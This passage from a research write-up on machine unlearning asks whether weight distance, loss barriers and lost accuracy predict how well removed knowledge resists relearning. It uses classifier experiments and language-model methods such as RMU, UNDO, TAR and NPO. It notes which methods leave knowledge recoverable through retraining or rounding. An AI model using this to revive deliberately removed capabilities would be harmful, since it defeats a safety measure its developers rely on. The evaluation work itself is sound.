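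How far the weights moved predicted resistance better than whether there was a barrier. One method was designed to create a barrier but moved the weights relatively little, and on CIFAR-10 it was less resistant than two methods designed to move the weights far. One of those two methods resembles UNDO, because it adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the damage on the retain set.

Neither a large distance between the old and new weights nor a loss barrier between them proves that knowledge was removed. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output of a network unchanged, but swapping enough of them moves the weights a long way and can create a barrier. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor also moves them a long way without erasing anything.

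### Whether the measures carry over to language models

Raw distances can't be compared directly between models of different sizes, because they depend on the number of weights. If each of eight billion weights changes by 0.0001, the distance is about 9. For the same distance, each weight in a classifier with 11 million weights would have to change by about 0.0027, or 27 times as much. Siddiqui and colleagues think that such small changes per weight explain why rounding revives forgotten knowledge in some language models but did not in their classifiers.

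Some evidence from language models supports the idea that larger changes make removal harder to reverse. UNDO's formula implies that the distance between the suppressed model and its damaged copy is proportional to α, and resistance to relearning rose with α. But the direction of the change also matters. Steering RMU's changes away from the dominant directions in the activations made dates much harder to recover, without adding general damage. No single threshold of PCA distance, which measures movement in the activations, separated the models that recovered from those that did not.

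Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, mixed the weights of original and unlearned language models in the same way. For a good part of the path from the original weights to the unlearned ones, the mixed models behaved much like the original. They then stopped reciting the targeted texts, and only later began to fail questions about them. Cheng and Amiri summarize this as "first suppress, then unlearn". This fits the idea that moving the weights a short distance only hides knowledge, but they measured outputs, so even the later stage may be suppression.

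Their other results give reasons not to rely on connectivity. They joined pairs of RMU models by a smooth curve along which scores on forgotten and retained material hardly changed, but a measure of privacy leakage swung between −100 and +100. They also compared unlearned models with models that had never been taught the material. Most methods left general performance about equal to the never-taught model's, but the straight path between the two models was not smooth on measures of forgetting. NPO was the exception. These experiments did not directly test whether distance from the original predicts resistance in a language model.

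### The best case for damage as a weak signal

Large changes to the weights tend to harm a model's other abilities, and they also make it more likely that the targeted knowledge is really gone. Damage and removal would then go together because they have a common cause. Siddiqui and colleagues found this pattern: the methods that resisted relearning best had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. It also appears within a single method, which trains on the retain set while steadily shrinking the weights. Longer unlearning gave these results:

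| Passes of unlearning | Accuracy on new pictures | Accuracy on forgotten pictures | The same, after retraining on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 92.5% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| 30 | 91.7% | 77.8% | 93.6% |
| 50 | 90.3% | 60.0% | 82.2% |
| 100 | 88.2% | 41.8% | 66.1% |

Among the five classifiers, lower general accuracy always came with less recovery from retraining, so the first two columns alone are enough to rank the classifiers correctly by their resistance.

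But these classifiers had lost less than six points of accuracy and were still far above the 10% expected from guessing. The table covers only mild damage, and extending it to a collapse is a guess. The damage was also mostly temporary. After retraining, the classifier in the last row was back to 92.8% on new pictures. With the noise method, a single pass of unlearning left accuracy at 84.5% on new pictures and 43.5% on the forgotten ones, and retraining raised these to 90.1% and 61.1%. General accuracy had largely recovered, but the classifier still got many of the forgotten pictures wrong, so the forgetting that lasted didn't depend on the model staying damaged.

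For language models, the pattern is weaker across different methods. TAR did severe damage but left much of the knowledge recoverable, and the RMU models at the lowest values of α could still relearn their dates after being reduced to guessing. The method of Xiao and colleagues that allowed the least recovery was also among the least damaging. Damage is therefore most useful for comparing runs of the same method on the same model. Even then, a developer who still has the original weights can calculate the distance from them directly, so there is little reason to infer it from how badly the model now performs.
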